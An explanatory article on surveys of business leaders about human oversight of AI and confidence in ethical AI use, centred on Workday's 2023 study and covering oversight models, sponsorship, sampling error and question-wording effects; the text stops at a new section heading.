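# Business leaders' support for human oversight of AI and their confidence in its ethical use: what surveys show

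## What the surveys ask, with a 2023 Workday study as the example

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can review, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Software companies, consultancies and research institutes regularly survey business leaders on whether they want such oversight, and often ask the same people whether companies use AI ethically. Support for oversight tends to be nearly unanimous, while confidence in ethical use tends to be much lower.

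A study from Workday, an American company that sells finance and human resources software, covers both human oversight and ethical use. Workday (2023) announced on 28 June 2023 that 93% of 1,000 business decision-makers wanted humans to take part in AI decision-making, while 29% were "very confident" that businesses were applying AI and machine learning ethically. Asked about five years ahead, 52% were very confident. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A fraud detector, for example, can learn from past transactions which patterns tend to go with fraud.

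### How Workday ran the study

Workday commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne, which collected the answers online in April and May 2023. The study consisted of 1,000 questionnaires and five longer interviews, according to the full report, Workday's *AI IQ* (2023). The respondents worked in human resources, finance or IT, in private and public organisations with at least 500 employees. All had some part in choosing or buying enterprise management software, which is what Workday sells. They ranged from board members to junior managers, so "business leader" in Workday's press releases means any manager with some say over software purchases.

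Four hundred respondents were in the Americas, 450 in "EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) and 150 in "APJ" (Asia-Pacific and Japan). The sample was less widely spread than these labels suggest, as Vanson Bourne's *AI IQ* (2023) lists only eight countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Australia and New Zealand. A Workday-sponsored article in the NZ Herald, *But about 75 per cent of companies not ready for AI*, places the 150 Asia-Pacific respondents in Australia and New Zealand. Vanson Bourne also wrote summaries of the results for Workday to use in its marketing, so Workday had a commercial interest in them.

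In the survey, 73% of respondents felt pressure, mostly from above, to increase AI adoption or investment. Workday reported on its blog that the reasons differed by department. IT leaders named competitiveness, human resources leaders named employee experience, and finance leaders named skills gaps. Of all respondents, 72% said that their organisation lacked the skills to implement AI and machine learning fully, and 74% said that senior leaders lacked general know-how. The respondents also judged whether businesses apply AI ethically, though 76% said that their own knowledge of AI applications needed improvement.

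Workday also issued figures for particular markets in June 2023. Its London release covers the UK and Ireland, its Paris release covers France, and its Madrid release covers all of EMEA.

| Share of respondents | All 1,000 | UK and Ireland | France | EMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want humans to take part in AI decision-making | 93% | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| Very confident that businesses apply AI ethically | 29% | 29% | 37% | 33% |
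| Feel pressure to implement AI | 73% | 65% | 74% | 68% |
| Say their organisation lacks the skills | 72% | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| Worry about the timeliness or reliability of the data | 77% | 69% | 74% | 72% |

Support for human participation hardly varied. Strong confidence varied more and was higher in EMEA than elsewhere. The share was 29% worldwide and 33% in EMEA, which implies about 26% for the Americas and Asia-Pacific together if Workday did not weight the answers. French respondents were the most confident group in the table and also the most in favour of human participation, which suggests that people can want oversight for reasons other than distrust of companies.

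Workday presents the EMEA results as worldwide ones in the body of its Madrid release, and Vanson Bourne's page lists 92% where Workday has 93%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings.

### Forms of human oversight

Workday has described the question behind the 93% in different ways: as being about humans being "involved" in AI decisions, having oversight of them, or assisting the AI. Such differences in wording can change how people answer. Under any of these descriptions, two respondents who both said yes could have had quite different roles for humans in mind.

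The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses a fairly demanding definition of oversight, in which at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The system need not contain AI. A benefits office whose computer applies fixed eligibility rules must also decide who checks the outcome.

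With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. In Workday's expense software, for example, an employee photographs a receipt, and the software reads the text and fills in the currency, tax and type of expense. Damian Leach, Workday's chief technology officer for Asia-Pacific and Japan, says in the NZ Herald article that a person reviews the entry before it goes through.

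With a **human on the loop**, the AI acts first and a person monitors it and can step in. A driver who watches the road while the car steers itself is one example. The EDPS points out that human judgment helps in that situation only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that allows quick intervention.

Oversight can also mean the power to decide whether a system should run at all. The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI call this "human-in-command". *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a summary on the research portal ERA Portal Austria, lists it with the other two as a way to provide oversight.

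The EU's AI Act combines several of these powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, companies that build high-risk AI systems have to design them so that the people in charge of oversight can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
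- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system
- halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

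Approval in advance can catch an error before it does harm, but somebody has to spend time on every decision. Monitoring takes less time per decision, but some errors take effect before anyone notices them. A stop button helps only if someone can tell when to press it. Workday's 93% could include both executives who wanted a signature on every AI output and executives who wanted an emergency switch.

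The EDPS calls human oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. Having a person in the loop is therefore not enough, since a manager who approves expense claims without reading them adds nothing.

### What "applied ethically" may cover

Workday's report did not define "ethically", so respondents had to supply their own meaning. The 2019 EU guidelines give an idea of the range of possible meanings. *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER, lists the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI: privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability, human oversight, technical safety, and the good of society and the environment.

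Software that ranks job applicants can raise most of these concerns at once. A respondent thinking of bias would wonder whether it unfairly ranks candidates of one sex or ethnic group lower. Someone thinking of privacy would ask whether the company may use applicants' data this way, and someone thinking of accountability would ask who answers for a wrong rejection and how the applicant can contest it. A company may handle one of these concerns well and another badly, but respondents can't say so when they are asked a single question about ethics.

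Of the managers in the Workday study, 48% named data security as a risk of implementing AI, 47% named accountability, and 39% put potential bias among their top three risks. A 2025 Workday survey used a similarly broad category, "ethics and governance concerns", which 44% of respondents cited. Computer Weekly reported that it included bias, data privacy and legal matters.

Human oversight is on the EU list, so the two headline questions overlap. For example, a respondent might think it unethical to leave a significant decision to software and suspect that many companies do so. That same opinion would lead them both to call human participation important and to decline to say they are "very confident" about ethics.

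### Principle, confidence and practice

A survey percentage can describe a principle, a level of confidence, a reported practice or an observed practice. In the expense software example, a manager who says that a person should review every claim is stating a principle. The same manager may also be confident that companies in general handle claims fairly, which is a belief about the world and could be mistaken. Both are **stated attitudes**, meaning what respondents say should be done or say they believe.

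If a manager says "In our company a person reviews every claim," that is a **reported practice**. It is closer to the facts, but the manager may be thinking of the written policy or may not know what employees actually do. An **observed practice** is something a company or manager does that someone other than the respondent can verify. For example, an auditor could use the software's logs to count how many claims a reviewer opened before approving them, and how many the reviewer changed.

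In the Workday study, the 93% figure measures support for a principle, and the 29% figure measures confidence. In Workday's main account, that confidence concerns AI in business generally, not the respondents' own employers. Neither figure measures what companies do, so a manager could be among the 93% and still work at a company where software rejects job applicants with no human check.

The study also includes some practices that respondents reported. More than 90% said they used AI in managing people, money or both, and IT decision-makers said that 94% of their organisations were investing in it. These measures are loose, since Workday describes AI use on its blog as ranging from small pilots to deployments across a whole enterprise. The study contains no direct observations of practice, because Vanson Bourne questioned managers and did not inspect their systems or records.

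The two headline figures do not contradict each other, because one concerns how companies should make decisions and the other how well they were behaving in the spring of 2023. A person can strongly want a rule because they doubt that others follow it, or can take the need for it for granted while thinking that companies are behaving well.

### Reading the 29%

A **top-box share** is the percentage of respondents who choose the highest answer on a scale. A top-two-box share also includes those who choose the next-highest answer. The 29% is a top-box share because it counts only those who said "very confident". Workday did not publish the scale or the figures for the other answers.

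The missing answers matter a good deal. Suppose that the scale had four steps, and consider two invented sets of results.

| Answer | Invented case A | Invented case B |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 29% | 29% |
| Fairly confident | 51% | 16% |
| Not very confident | 15% | 35% |
| Not at all confident | 5% | 20% |
| Top-two-box share | 80% | 45% |

The top-box share is the same in case A, where most managers think that businesses are doing reasonably well, and in case B, where most have serious doubts. The remaining 71% in the Workday study therefore did not necessarily think that companies use AI unethically; many may have been fairly confident.

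The same caution applies to the 52% for five years ahead. The 23-point rise could come entirely from people who were already fairly confident and expected to become more so.

The 93% may also combine several answers. Workday reports it as the share who "believe it is important" for a human to assist the AI, which could include both "very important" and "fairly important", or both "strongly agree" and "agree". If so, comparing the 93% with the 29% sets everyone who answered favourably on one scale against only the most emphatic people on another, and part of the 64-point difference comes from how the answers were counted.

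If both percentages cover all 1,000 respondents, some conclusions hold whatever the scales were. Since 93% thought human participation important and 71% were not very confident in the ethics of current practice, a majority of at least 64% (93 + 71 − 100) held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 22% of the sample thought human participation important and were very confident. That is at least three quarters of the very confident managers, so oversight had wide support even in that group.

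### AI agents since 2023

The Workday study is now dated, as its respondents answered about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Workday's chief technology officer, Jim Stratton, opened the report by crediting ChatGPT with making the shift to AI tangible for everyone. The uses respondents described included forecasting, fraud detection, applicant tracking and payroll. In much of this work, the software produces a prediction or recommendation, and there is a natural point at which a person can accept or reject it.

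In November and December 2023, the research firm FT Longitude surveyed 1,375 business leaders and 4,000 employees in 15 countries for another Workday study. Workday (2024) published the results in January 2024 and repeated the earlier figures of 72% and 76% on missing skills and knowledge.

By 2025 the subject had changed to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions rather than only producing text or predictions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, dates the wave of AI agents from the end of 2024. Examples in its report, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, include booking trips, debugging code and negotiating purchases, all with minimal human supervision.

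Hanover Research surveyed 2,950 decision-makers and software implementation leaders in May and June 2025 for Workday's *Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI* (2025), which reported that 82% of organisations were expanding their use of AI agents. The figure is self-reported, and an expansion can start from very little use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) warns in *What agentic AI is and does* against confusing adoption with maturity, noting that software developers still see room to improve agents' security, privacy and accuracy. Only 24% of respondents to the 2025 survey were comfortable with agents that operate in the background without human knowledge.

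Agents make the principle behind the 93% harder to apply. One task may involve dozens of steps, each depending on the last, and a person who approved all of them would save little time by using the agent. A person who approves only the final result may learn too late that the agent has sent an email or placed an order. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international expert review, AI models are also less reliable on projects with many steps, where a reviewer has the most to follow.

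Singapore's government proposed a middle course in January 2026. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) presented its framework for agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should limit in advance what an agent may do and which tools and data it can reach, and define the significant checkpoints at which a human has to approve the next step.

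## Who answers these surveys and who pays for them

Companies that sell software or advice pay for most of the published surveys of business leaders on AI. The sponsor decides what to ask, and a research firm finds respondents, often through an opt-in panel (a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys) or an expert network (an agency that pays professionals to share what they know about their industry). Screening questions about job and company size limit the survey to the people the sponsor wants, and quotas fix how many come from each country or department. The sponsor then chooses which results to put in a press release.

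### From the brief to the press release

Vanson Bourne writes on its page about its 2023 study for Workday that it wanted to find out how organisations were building AI skills and preparing for the future of work. It does not list human oversight as part of that purpose, although the 93% figure became the first finding in the press release.

The screening would have excluded a company lawyer or compliance officer, who might know more than a software buyer about how the company controls its AI.

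Country quotas affect a survey's overall result most when answers differ widely between countries. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). Several markets supplied exactly 200 respondents and others exactly 100, which suggests that BCG set quotas. Among the 640 chief executives in the sample, the share confident that AI would pay off ran from 44% in the UK to 76% in India. A sample split evenly between those two countries would give 60%, while one with four British chief executives for every Indian one would give about 50%.

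A sponsor's choice of which results to publicise can also matter. Workday's press release, *Findings Reveal Business Leader Sentiment Around AI in the Enterprise* (2023), reports that 80% of respondents agreed that AI helps employees work more efficiently and make better decisions. The full report adds that 68% said AI was not accessible at their organisation, and that only 4% said their AI deployments had not fallen short of expectations. The release links to the full report but omits both of these figures, so a journalist who read only the release would not have seen them.

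A smaller poll shows how much a headline can depend on which answers the writer combines. AI Infra Summit, a conference organiser, polled 29 senior executives at an event in April 2026. Half said the hype around AI agents was justified, a quarter said agents deserved more hype, and a quarter said they had too much. The Next Web reported the result as *75% of C-suite leaders say agentic AI lives up to the hype*, with "or is underestimated" added in the full headline. The same answers would support a headline saying that 75% think the hype is justified or overdone. The Next Web does warn readers that the sample is tiny and that the organiser has an interest in selling conference tickets.

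### Sampling error

A survey of some managers will differ by chance from a survey of all of them. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For Workday's 93%, the square root of 0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000 is about 0.008, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a range this way each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

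| Respondents | Result | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | ±1.6 points | 91.4–94.6% |
| 1,000 | 29% | ±2.8 points | 26.2–31.8% |
| 202 | 26% | ±6 points | 20–32% |
| 29 | 50% | ±18 points | 32–68% |

The first two rows are Workday's headline figures. The accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of 202 leaders, and the AI Infra Summit poll had 29 respondents. Half of 29 is not a whole number, so at least one person probably skipped the question that produced the poll's 50% figure.

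The margin of error is larger when a sponsor reports on only part of its sample. If Workday's UK and Ireland release were based on 150 respondents, a result of 29% would have a margin of about 7 points, and small differences between that release and the worldwide one could easily be due to chance.

The margin-of-error formula assumes that chance alone decided who took part, but managers who never joined an opt-in panel had no chance of being surveyed. If managers who like technology are more likely to join, a sample of 10,000 will be as slanted as a sample of 1,000, even though its reported margin is smaller. The margins in the table are therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in a commissioned survey.

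Even when a survey's sample is chosen at random, most of those selected may not reply. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, reports that the Census Bureau contacts firms in groups of 200,000 for its business survey. In late 2025 it received about 20,000 responses per round, or roughly one in ten.

### Impostors and careless answers

Panel members usually receive a small payment, which gives some of them a reason to claim a job they don't have. The problem is worse when a survey targets a rare group. Suppose that 100 members of a panel of 10,000 are senior executives, and that 3% of the other 9,900 claim to be. The survey then admits 297 impostors and at most 100 executives, so about three quarters of its respondents are not executives.

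Real figures can be as bad as this invented one. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Chandler and Paolacci that puts the share of impostors in paid online surveys of narrowly defined groups as high as 80%. That is a worst case, not an estimate for Workday's study, in which Vanson Bourne used several levels of screening. Screening works less well when candidates can guess which answers will qualify them.

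Careless respondents cause a different error, and its direction depends on the question. If one person in ten chose at random between yes and no, true support of 98% would come out at about 93%. On a four-step confidence scale, about a quarter of random answers would fall on the top step, which is close enough to 29% that they would hardly change that figure. Respondents who agree with everything to finish sooner would raise support for oversight, and possibly confidence too. Careless answers could have made Workday's 93% too low or too high, but there is less reason to think that random clicking produced the low share of "very confident" answers.

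### Why estimates of AI use range from 18% to over 90%

AI use is a useful test of survey methods because several organisations have measured it in different ways. In Workday's 2023 study, over 90% of respondents said they used AI to manage people, money or both. But when Vanson Bourne asked what stage their organisation had reached, 16% said it was only exploring AI and 2% said it had no plans. If everyone answered both questions, at least 8% reported using AI at an organisation that had not reached the pilot stage. Some may have been counting AI features in software they had bought. On average, such products accounted for 57% of an organisation's AI uses in the study.

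The Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, two and a half years later. Company size explains much of the difference. Workday's respondents all came from organisations with at least 500 employees, while Allen shows that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI most.

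A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put AI use in the United States at 78% in November 2025, within weeks of the Census figure of 18%. Neither body had a product to sell. In the Atlanta survey, 27% of responses came from firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 2% in the Census survey. The Atlanta survey also weights firms by employment, so its 78% estimates the share of workers at firms that use AI, while the 18% estimates the share of firms. For example, if one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that does.

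Allen adds that the results may also depend on who answers, since senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. This would be **social desirability bias**, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Soon after generative AI became popular, leaders may instead have felt pressure not to report using it, because companies were worried about security. Allen does not say how large either effect is.

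The Atlanta survey is one of four that Yotzov and colleagues combined. They asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The share was 78% in the United States, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

The surveys that Yotzov and colleagues describe recruit respondents differently from a typical commissioned survey. They randomly sample firms with at least ten employees, and recruiters then telephone executives and move them to an online panel. In the United States and the UK, the recruiters confirm each person's position and company, and respondents are not paid. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, draws firms from the business register and also includes firms with fewer than ten employees. Macquarie University runs the Australian survey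 and checks for falsified responses.

The researchers also found that the sales and employment figures American and British respondents reported over roughly a decade closely followed official statistics. This is good evidence that the respondents are who they say they are and know their companies, though it does not prove that their answers about AI are accurate. Participation is still voluntary, and Yotzov and colleagues list wanting to maintain relations with the central bank among the motives for taking part.

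The team repeated the survey in summer 2026 with nearly 9,000 executives, adding Canada, Mexico and South Africa, and found that 78% of firms used AI, coincidentally the same as the earlier American figure. Part of the rise from 69% is probably real growth, since use in the British panel alone rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, and part may come from adding the new countries. In the first wave, the researchers weighted each country's result by its number of responses, so countries with larger samples had more influence on the average.

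| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workday, spring 2023 | 1,000 managers at organisations with 500 or more employees | over 90% |
| US Census Bureau, December 2025 | American firms of all sizes | 18% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | American executives, weighted by employment | 78% |
| Four-country survey, winter 2025–26 | nearly 6,000 executives, mostly weighted by employment | 69% |
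| Seven-country survey, summer 2026 | nearly 9,000 executives | 78% |

The surveys also asked different questions. The Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The four-country survey listed technologies, including text generation and robotics, and counted a firm as using AI if it ticked any of them. Workday asked about managing people and money.

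Executives at firms that use AI may also know little about it. In the four-country survey, 28% of the executives did not use AI themselves in a typical week, and average use was 1.5 hours a week. By summer 2026, the average had risen to 2.1 hours. Many people who answer surveys about the ethics of AI therefore have only light experience of it.

### Chief executives and their colleagues

Leaders of different rank may see the same company differently. In BCG's 2026 survey, 62% of chief executives chose "Confident AI will pay off" as the best description of how they felt about investing in AI, compared with 48% of non-technology executives outside the top management team. A sponsor could get a more confident result by recruiting more chief executives, without changing the question.

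BCG offers two explanations. People who are closer to a change tend to feel better about it, and chief executives have built careers on managing change. Or chief executives may not see how hard AI is to implement, while executives nearer the daily work have a more realistic view. The survey cannot distinguish between the two because it measured confidence, not whether the investments paid off. Chief executives also have a personal stake, since half of them believed their job depended on getting AI right.

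The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) repeats the finding that chief executives are more optimistic than their colleagues. It draws on the same BCG survey, so it adds no new evidence.

Yotzov and colleagues provide firmer evidence that executives and workers differ in what they expect AI to do, though their subject is different from BCG's. They put their questions to executives and also to about 3,000 American workers. The workers expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, whereas American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%.

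Chief executives and board members can differ even on who is in charge of AI. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 625 people, 47% of chief executives said they were leading AI implementation, while 39% of board members said the chief executive was. In BCG's other 2026 survey, 72% of chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI. These figures can all be right, because deciding and implementing are different jobs, but a report that quoted only the 72% would make chief executives look much more involved.

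### A university survey

*Center for Global Business Survey of U.S. Business Executives Assesses AI Impact* (2024), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, presents a survey with no commercial sponsor. A US Department of Education grant partly funded the survey, and Kislaya Prasad, a research professor at the school, designed it. The 885 respondents were executives and middle managers at American for-profit companies, mostly in eight sectors including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and retail.

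Almost 58% said their firm used AI in some way, 35% said it did not, and 7% were unsure. People who are unsure have to guess when a survey offers no "don't know" option. The 58% is much lower than Workday's figure from a year earlier, as one would expect from a sample not limited to software buyers at large organisations.

About 75% of Prasad's respondents strongly or somewhat supported a legal duty to be transparent about AI use and data collection, and a similar share supported independent audits of algorithmic bias. Both figures combine strong and moderate support, so they do not show how many respondents felt strongly.

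The respondents had a personal stake in AI. About 20% were very or extremely concerned about how AI might affect their career prospects within five years. The share was 26% among those who made decisions about AI at their company and 47% among those in finance and insurance.

Academic researchers can also have a cause. In *AI Is Moving Fast; AI Regulation Needs to Catch Up*, Prasad used the survey to argue that the federal government should regulate AI. A reader who discounts Workday's figures because it sells software should ask the same questions of a professor who favours regulation. In both cases, the survey's sample and wording are a better guide to its quality than the motive behind it.

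### What sponsors gain

A survey showing that managers want people to stay in control of AI, and doubt that businesses apply it ethically, is useful to a company selling software that promises to help with both. Workday's press release quotes its chief technology officer on the need for "partners who are committed to responsible AI". Workday's full report advises businesses to "lean on external partners" for skills they lack and ends with a page headed "Workday and AI: natural partners". On its own page, Vanson Bourne counts it as a success that Workday used the results to position its brand as a leader in the future of work.

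A consultancy can use the same two findings to sell advice on governance. BCG's survey also serves a broader interest in getting companies to invest in AI. It recommends that chief executives commit money to AI "decisively" and close the confidence gap between themselves and their subordinates. BCG thus treats the doubts as something to overcome, although it accepts that the doubters may be the more realistic group.

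It is harder to show that sponsorship changes the answers. None of these surveys ran a clean test by putting the same questions to similar executives under the names of different sponsors. Comparing published figures can mislead, because differences in sample and weighting can produce a very large gap even between surveys whose sponsors have no AI advice to sell. The Census Bureau put AI use at 18%, while the Atlanta Fed put it at 78%. Yotzov and colleagues note that McKinsey, another consultancy, reported AI use at 88% of organisations in 2025. The ten-point difference between McKinsey and the Atlanta Fed may come from the question or the countries covered.

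There is better evidence that sponsors influence which results are published. Workday's release reported that 80% saw benefits but left out the 4% whose deployments had met expectations. Such selection can mislead even when every published number is correct. Readers can guard against it by looking for the full questionnaire and all the answers, which matter more than the sponsor's name.

Workday's commercial interest does not make the 93% figure false. The company also published results that do little to sell AI, such as the 77% who were concerned about the quality of their organisation's data. The Maryland respondents, whose survey was not paid for by a software company, went much further than agreeing that human involvement is important. They supported checks on AI that would legally bind their own employers.

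## How question wording changes the share who support human oversight

The wording of a survey question can change the result. Workday describes its 93% finding in three ways, each implying that respondents agreed to something different, and its full report does not include the question they were asked.

### Three descriptions of one result

Workday opened its June 2023 press release by reporting that 93% of business leaders believe humans "should be involved" in AI decision-making. Later in the release, it reported that 93% thought it important for humans "to have oversight" of AI when making significant decisions. On its blog, Workday wrote that 93% thought it important for a human "to assist" AI with such decisions, "rather than allowing the technologies to do it alone".

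Suppose an AI system decides which suppliers a company will drop. An analyst who uploads the delivery records is involved in the decision and assists the AI, but cannot stop it. An auditor who can reverse any decision within a month has oversight without assisting in the decisions.

A respondent who agrees that humans "should be involved" accepts a rule that covers all AI decisions, including trivial ones, but requires very little involvement. A person could satisfy it just by uploading the records.

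Managers who agree that "oversight" is important want someone to have real power over the AI, but only in significant decisions. Agreeing is weaker than demanding oversight, because a manager can consider it important and still drop it when it costs too much.

In the "assist" version, the AI seems to make the decision while the human helps. The only alternative in the wording is for AI to make significant decisions entirely alone, which few managers would endorse. Some of the remaining 7% may even have wanted more human control, because they thought AI should assist people and not the other way round.

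The "assist" version is probably closest to the original question, because Workday used the same words in the full report. In that report, Workday also recommends that people make the final decision and that AI never fully control one, which goes further than any of the three descriptions. The 93% figure is not evidence that managers agree with this recommendation.

### Workday's next study

FT Longitude's survey for Workday in late 2023 included two statements about oversight, and far fewer than 93% of leaders agreed with either. Workday's *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2024) gives the wording of both statements and the scale, which ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Workday counted answers of 4 or 5 as agreement.

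| Statement | Leaders | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI application with significant risks should remain under human control | 70% | 69% |
| The development and use of AI should make human review and intervention easy | 70% | 66% |

The report presents these figures in a chart. The technology news site Tech Monitor and *Workers have some misgivings about AI, amid software scandal*, from the marketing information service WARC, both give 70% and 69% for the statement on human control, which leaves 66% as the employees' figure for review. WARC is a useful second check because Tech Monitor reversed another result, reporting that 42% of employees believed their company clearly understood what to automate, when 42% believed it did not.

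The two studies differ in many ways besides wording, so the new wording may not explain the fall from 93% to 70%.

| | 2023 study | 2024 study (leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| Research firm | Vanson Bourne | FT Longitude |
| Survey period | April–May 2023 | November–December 2023 |
| Respondents | 1,000 managers, from junior managers to board members | 1,375 top executives and directors |
| Countries | 8 | 15 |
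| What respondents judged | Whether human assistance is important | Whether they agree with a statement |
| Qualifier | "significant decisions" | "significant risks" in one statement, none in the other |
| Alternative mentioned | AI deciding alone | None |
| Scale | Unknown | Five points |
| Midpoint | Unknown | Yes |
| Answers counted | Unknown | Top two |

Sampling error cannot explain a difference this large. If FT Longitude had drawn its 1,375 respondents at random, the margin of error for a 70% result would be about 2.4 points.

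Seniority probably explains little of the difference either. The 2024 study counted department managers and supervisors as employees, not leaders. But leaders and employees answered the 2024 statements nearly the same way, so moving some managers between the groups would hardly change the results.

The midpoint could account for the whole difference between the two studies, and leaders in both could have held the same opinions. Suppose 70% of leaders agreed with a statement, 25% chose the midpoint and 5% disagreed. If there had been no midpoint and the 25% had split in the same proportions as everyone else, 93% (70/75) would have agreed. These figures are invented because Workday did not publish the shares who chose the midpoint or disagreed.

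Leaders' views may also have changed during 2023. Only a survey that puts different wordings to similar people at the same time can isolate the effect of the wording. Survey researchers have run many such experiments on other subjects. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman's 1981 review for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, covers work on acquiescence (the tendency to agree with whatever is asked), balanced questions, midpoints and "don't know" answers.

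### Acquiescence and forced choice

An **agree–disagree question** asks respondents how much they agree with a statement. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which is called **acquiescence**. They may want to be polite or finish quickly, or they may think of reasons for the statement before reasons against it.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed how wording affects agreement in an experiment described in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. They randomly divided a national sample of Americans into groups and gave them opposite statements about crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. About 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals.

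The two shares add up to 117%. Because random groups should hold roughly the same opinions, this implies that at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

Another group answered a **forced-choice question**, which presents both views and asks the respondent to pick one. About 46% blamed individuals and 54% blamed social conditions. The agree–disagree format had therefore produced a clear majority for blaming individuals, which was the minority view when respondents had to choose.

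Other studies have found similar results. In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, a review of the research, Krosnick and Presser (2009) report that across eight studies, an average of 14 percentage points more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view in a forced-choice question. They estimate that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, has an average effect of about 10 points. They also find it more common among people with less education, so it may be weaker among executives than in the general public.

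How much acquiescence inflates a result depends on how many people already agree. Let t be the share who really hold a view, and let a be the fraction of everyone else who agree anyway. The survey will then show

t + a(1 − t).

If 20% of people who do not support human oversight still agree with a survey statement favoring it, a result of 70% corresponds to real support of 62.5%, and a result of 93% to real support of about 91%. For real support of 50% to produce a result of 93%, 86% of the people who did not hold the view would have to agree with the statement. This tendency to agree, called acquiescence, could have added several points to the 2024 figures, but it is unlikely to have produced the nearly unanimous 2023 results by itself.

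Asking whether something is important instead of whether people agree does not necessarily prevent acquiescence. *The Pragmatic American*, a study of public opinion on crime, notes that acquiescence also affects other types of question when all the statements in a set are worded in the same direction. Both of the 2024 oversight statements favour human control. If FT Longitude had reversed one of them, for example by asking whether companies should let AI run without human review, a respondent who agreed with everything would have contradicted themselves.

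Workday's "assist" wording partly resembles a forced choice because it mentions the alternative of letting AI decide alone, but it presents that alternative as something to reject. A true forced-choice question would let respondents pick that alternative and would describe it as its supporters would, perhaps as letting AI act immediately and checking a sample of decisions afterwards.

### Verbs, qualifiers and costs

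Two questions can describe the same policy and still get different answers. In 1941, the American researcher Donald Rugg reported an experiment on public speeches against democracy. Asked whether the United States should allow them, 62% of respondents said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Refusing to allow something and forbidding it have the same practical effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

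Workday's survey questions use only mild verbs. A manager who thinks it is important for a human to assist with significant decisions might hesitate to say that companies should forbid AI from making those decisions alone, although the two positions are close.

A **qualifier** is a word or phrase that limits a statement or adds a reason for it. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam arose elsewhere. Adding the qualifier "to stop a communist takeover" raised support by about 15 percentage points. The phrase gave people a reason to say yes and changed which situations they had in mind.

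The word "significant" in the oversight questions similarly draws respondents' attention to cases where human control is easiest to defend, such as dismissing an employee, and lets them decide which decisions count. One manager may count every payment above $500 as significant and another only the sale of a subsidiary, yet both can agree with the statement.

In the 2024 study, the same leaders judged one statement with "significant" and one without it on the same scale, which allows a partial test of the qualifier's effect. Support was 70% for both. The qualifier may have had no effect, or its effect may have been offset because keeping an application "under human control" is a stricter requirement than making review easy. Either way, these figures are not evidence that a missing qualifier caused the fall from 93%.

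None of Workday's descriptions mentions any drawbacks of oversight. In January 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested how mentioning a drawback affected support. 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%.

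Human review takes staff time. If a company receives 5,000 invoices a day and a person needs two minutes to check each, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours a day, the work of roughly 21 full-time employees. A manager who learned this might still want oversight but prefer to check only the largest invoices.

Researchers can measure several such trade-offs at once with a **conjoint experiment**. They show respondents policies whose features vary at random, then calculate how much each feature changes the chance that people prefer a policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg, uses this method to study the public's preferences about AI regulation in workplaces, policing and warfare. A version for executives could vary who reviews the AI's decisions, how long review takes and how many errors it catches.

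### Midpoints and "don't know"

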